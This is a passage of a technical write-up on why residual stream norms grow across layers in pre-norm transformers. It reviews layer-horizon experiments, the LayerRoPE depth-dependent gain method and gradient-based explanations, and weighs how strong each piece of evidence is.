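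Llama 3.1 8B and 405B also have the drop, so it isn't specific to one model size. Relative update sizes stay steadier in Qwen 3 8B and especially Qwen 3 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones, the reverse of Llama. A sharp mid-network drop is therefore not a general property of pre-norm transformers.

### Outweighing old content

The measurements so far concern how later updates become longer. Why training favors this is a separate question, and the answers are more speculative.

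The explanation favored in the survey is that a layer can outweigh old content more easily than it can cancel it. Exact cancellation requires knowing the stream's length, which normalization removes from the layer's input. If each layer writes slightly longer vectors than the one before, old content makes up a shrinking part of the stream. This reduces old content slowly. At a growth factor of 1.045 per layer, a vector would take 52 layers to shrink to a tenth of its relative length, which is more layers than GPT2-XL has.

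The explanation also doesn't show why the growth would be exponential, since any increase in the norm dilutes old content. Exponential growth makes the rate of dilution constant, so a vector loses the same fraction of its influence over ten layers whichever layer wrote it. The survey gives no reason why a model would benefit from a constant rate.

One of the survey's researchers proposed an experiment relevant to this idea, and another researcher ran it on GPT-2 models. Each layer read only the updates from the most recent k layers instead of the full stream. If growth makes old content unimportant, a fairly small k, called the layer horizon, should be enough for nearly normal predictions.

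GPT-2 small showed no such horizon. In GPT2-XL, the loss was nearly 9 at the shortest horizons and approached its normal value of 3.14 as k increased, with the steepest improvement between 10 and 25. For comparison, at a growth factor of 1.045, the stream from 10 layers earlier is 64% as long as the current one, and the stream from 25 layers earlier is 33% as long. Content old enough to be short relative to the stream therefore did matter less. (The write-up describes k as a number of sublayers in one place and of layers elsewhere. If it means sublayers, the corresponding figures are 80% and 58%.)

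The result is weaker evidence than it seems because a longer horizon also affects fewer layers. At a horizon of 25, the first 25 or so of the 48 layers still receive everything they normally would, so some improvement is inevitable. The write-up acknowledges this and suggests applying the limit only from layer 20 onward, for horizons up to 20. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model whose norm grows more slowly. Even without norm growth, later layers might rely on recent outputs because those contain the most processed information.

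Results from Llama fit the explanation less well. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates. Layers in that half seem to use mostly content already in the stream by the middle of the network, rather than each other's recent outputs. Layers in the first half tend to write against the stream, which also shows that a model can reduce existing content directly. However, a negative cosine with the whole stream doesn't mean that a layer has deleted any particular vector.

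The idea that growth serves to outweigh old content therefore remains a conjecture. The horizon experiment tested one of its consequences in two models, but no experiment has tested whether the need to remove old content causes the growth.

### Gains as a code for depth

*LayerRoPE* interprets the rising and rotating gains as a code for a layer's position in the network. Its name refers to RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating vectors inside attention. The regular pattern in the gains is an observation, but calling it a code implies that the network uses it to represent a layer's position.

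An ordinary transformer does not obviously need such a code. Attention applies the same weights at every token position, so it needs position information as input, whereas each layer has its own weights and can learn its own behavior without a label. Larger gains might simply serve to write longer updates.

The researchers tested a related claim by making the gains depend on layer depth. At each of four places in a layer, their method uses one gain vector shared across layers, then scales and rotates it by a learned function of the layer number. At 1.3 billion parameters, the method matched the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model while using an estimated 3.4 times less compute. In a smaller experiment on Peri-LN models, scaling without rotation gave about 79% of the full method's improvement in loss.

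These models also had larger streams. In one comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, the final variance was four times that of the ordinary pre-norm model, so the norm was about twice as large. The learned factors shrank later layers' inputs and enlarged their outputs, by 6 to 25 times between the first layer and the last. This is good evidence that a growing stream doesn't necessarily harm a model. It isn't evidence for exponential growth, because the method only allows scaling by a power of the layer number. Even in a 25-fold increase, the factor doubles from the first layer to the second but rises by only about 4% at the last step.

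The method also improved looped models, which apply the same layers several times. Each layer had the same depth index on every pass, so the improvement can't have come from a code telling the layer which pass it was in. The results support depth-dependent scaling as a design choice, but the idea that ordinary models use their gains to encode position is an interpretation. A more direct test of that idea would be to swap the gains of two layers in a trained model and correct for the change in size.

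### Gradients

A reader of the survey proposed that the exponential growth has the same cause as vanishing and exploding gradients. A gradient is multiplied by a similar factor at each layer it passes back through, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If the forward signal behaves the same way, its norm should also change exponentially. The reader predicted that the residual stream norm would shrink exponentially in post-norm transformers, which are more prone to vanishing gradients.

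One of the survey's researchers objected that pre-norm models avoid the problem because every layer's output has a direct path to the final scores. The reader agreed that they do, and added that diverging signals need not have growing norms and that normalization complicates the analysis. Later measurements also count against the prediction. In controlled runs by Kim and colleagues, the variance in post-norm models stayed nearly constant across layers.

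Other papers link gradients to the growth without claiming that gradients cause it. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) reports that gradients are smaller in the deeper layers of pre-norm models and that these layers contribute less as a result. *GPAS* argues that exponentially growing variance lets the residual connection dominate the sublayers' outputs and limits what deep layers can learn. To counter this, it scales down the stream while leaving the gradients unchanged.

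This argument, like the similar claim in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, fits slower growth better than exponential growth. The residual connection becomes more dominant when the updates grow more slowly than the stream, as in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

Smaller gradients wouldn't necessarily produce smaller weight changes either. Optimizers such as AdamW divide each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which removes most of the difference in scale between layers. A gradient-based explanation would need to show why training still makes later layers add larger vectors to the residual stream, and neither the reader's proposal nor these papers show this.
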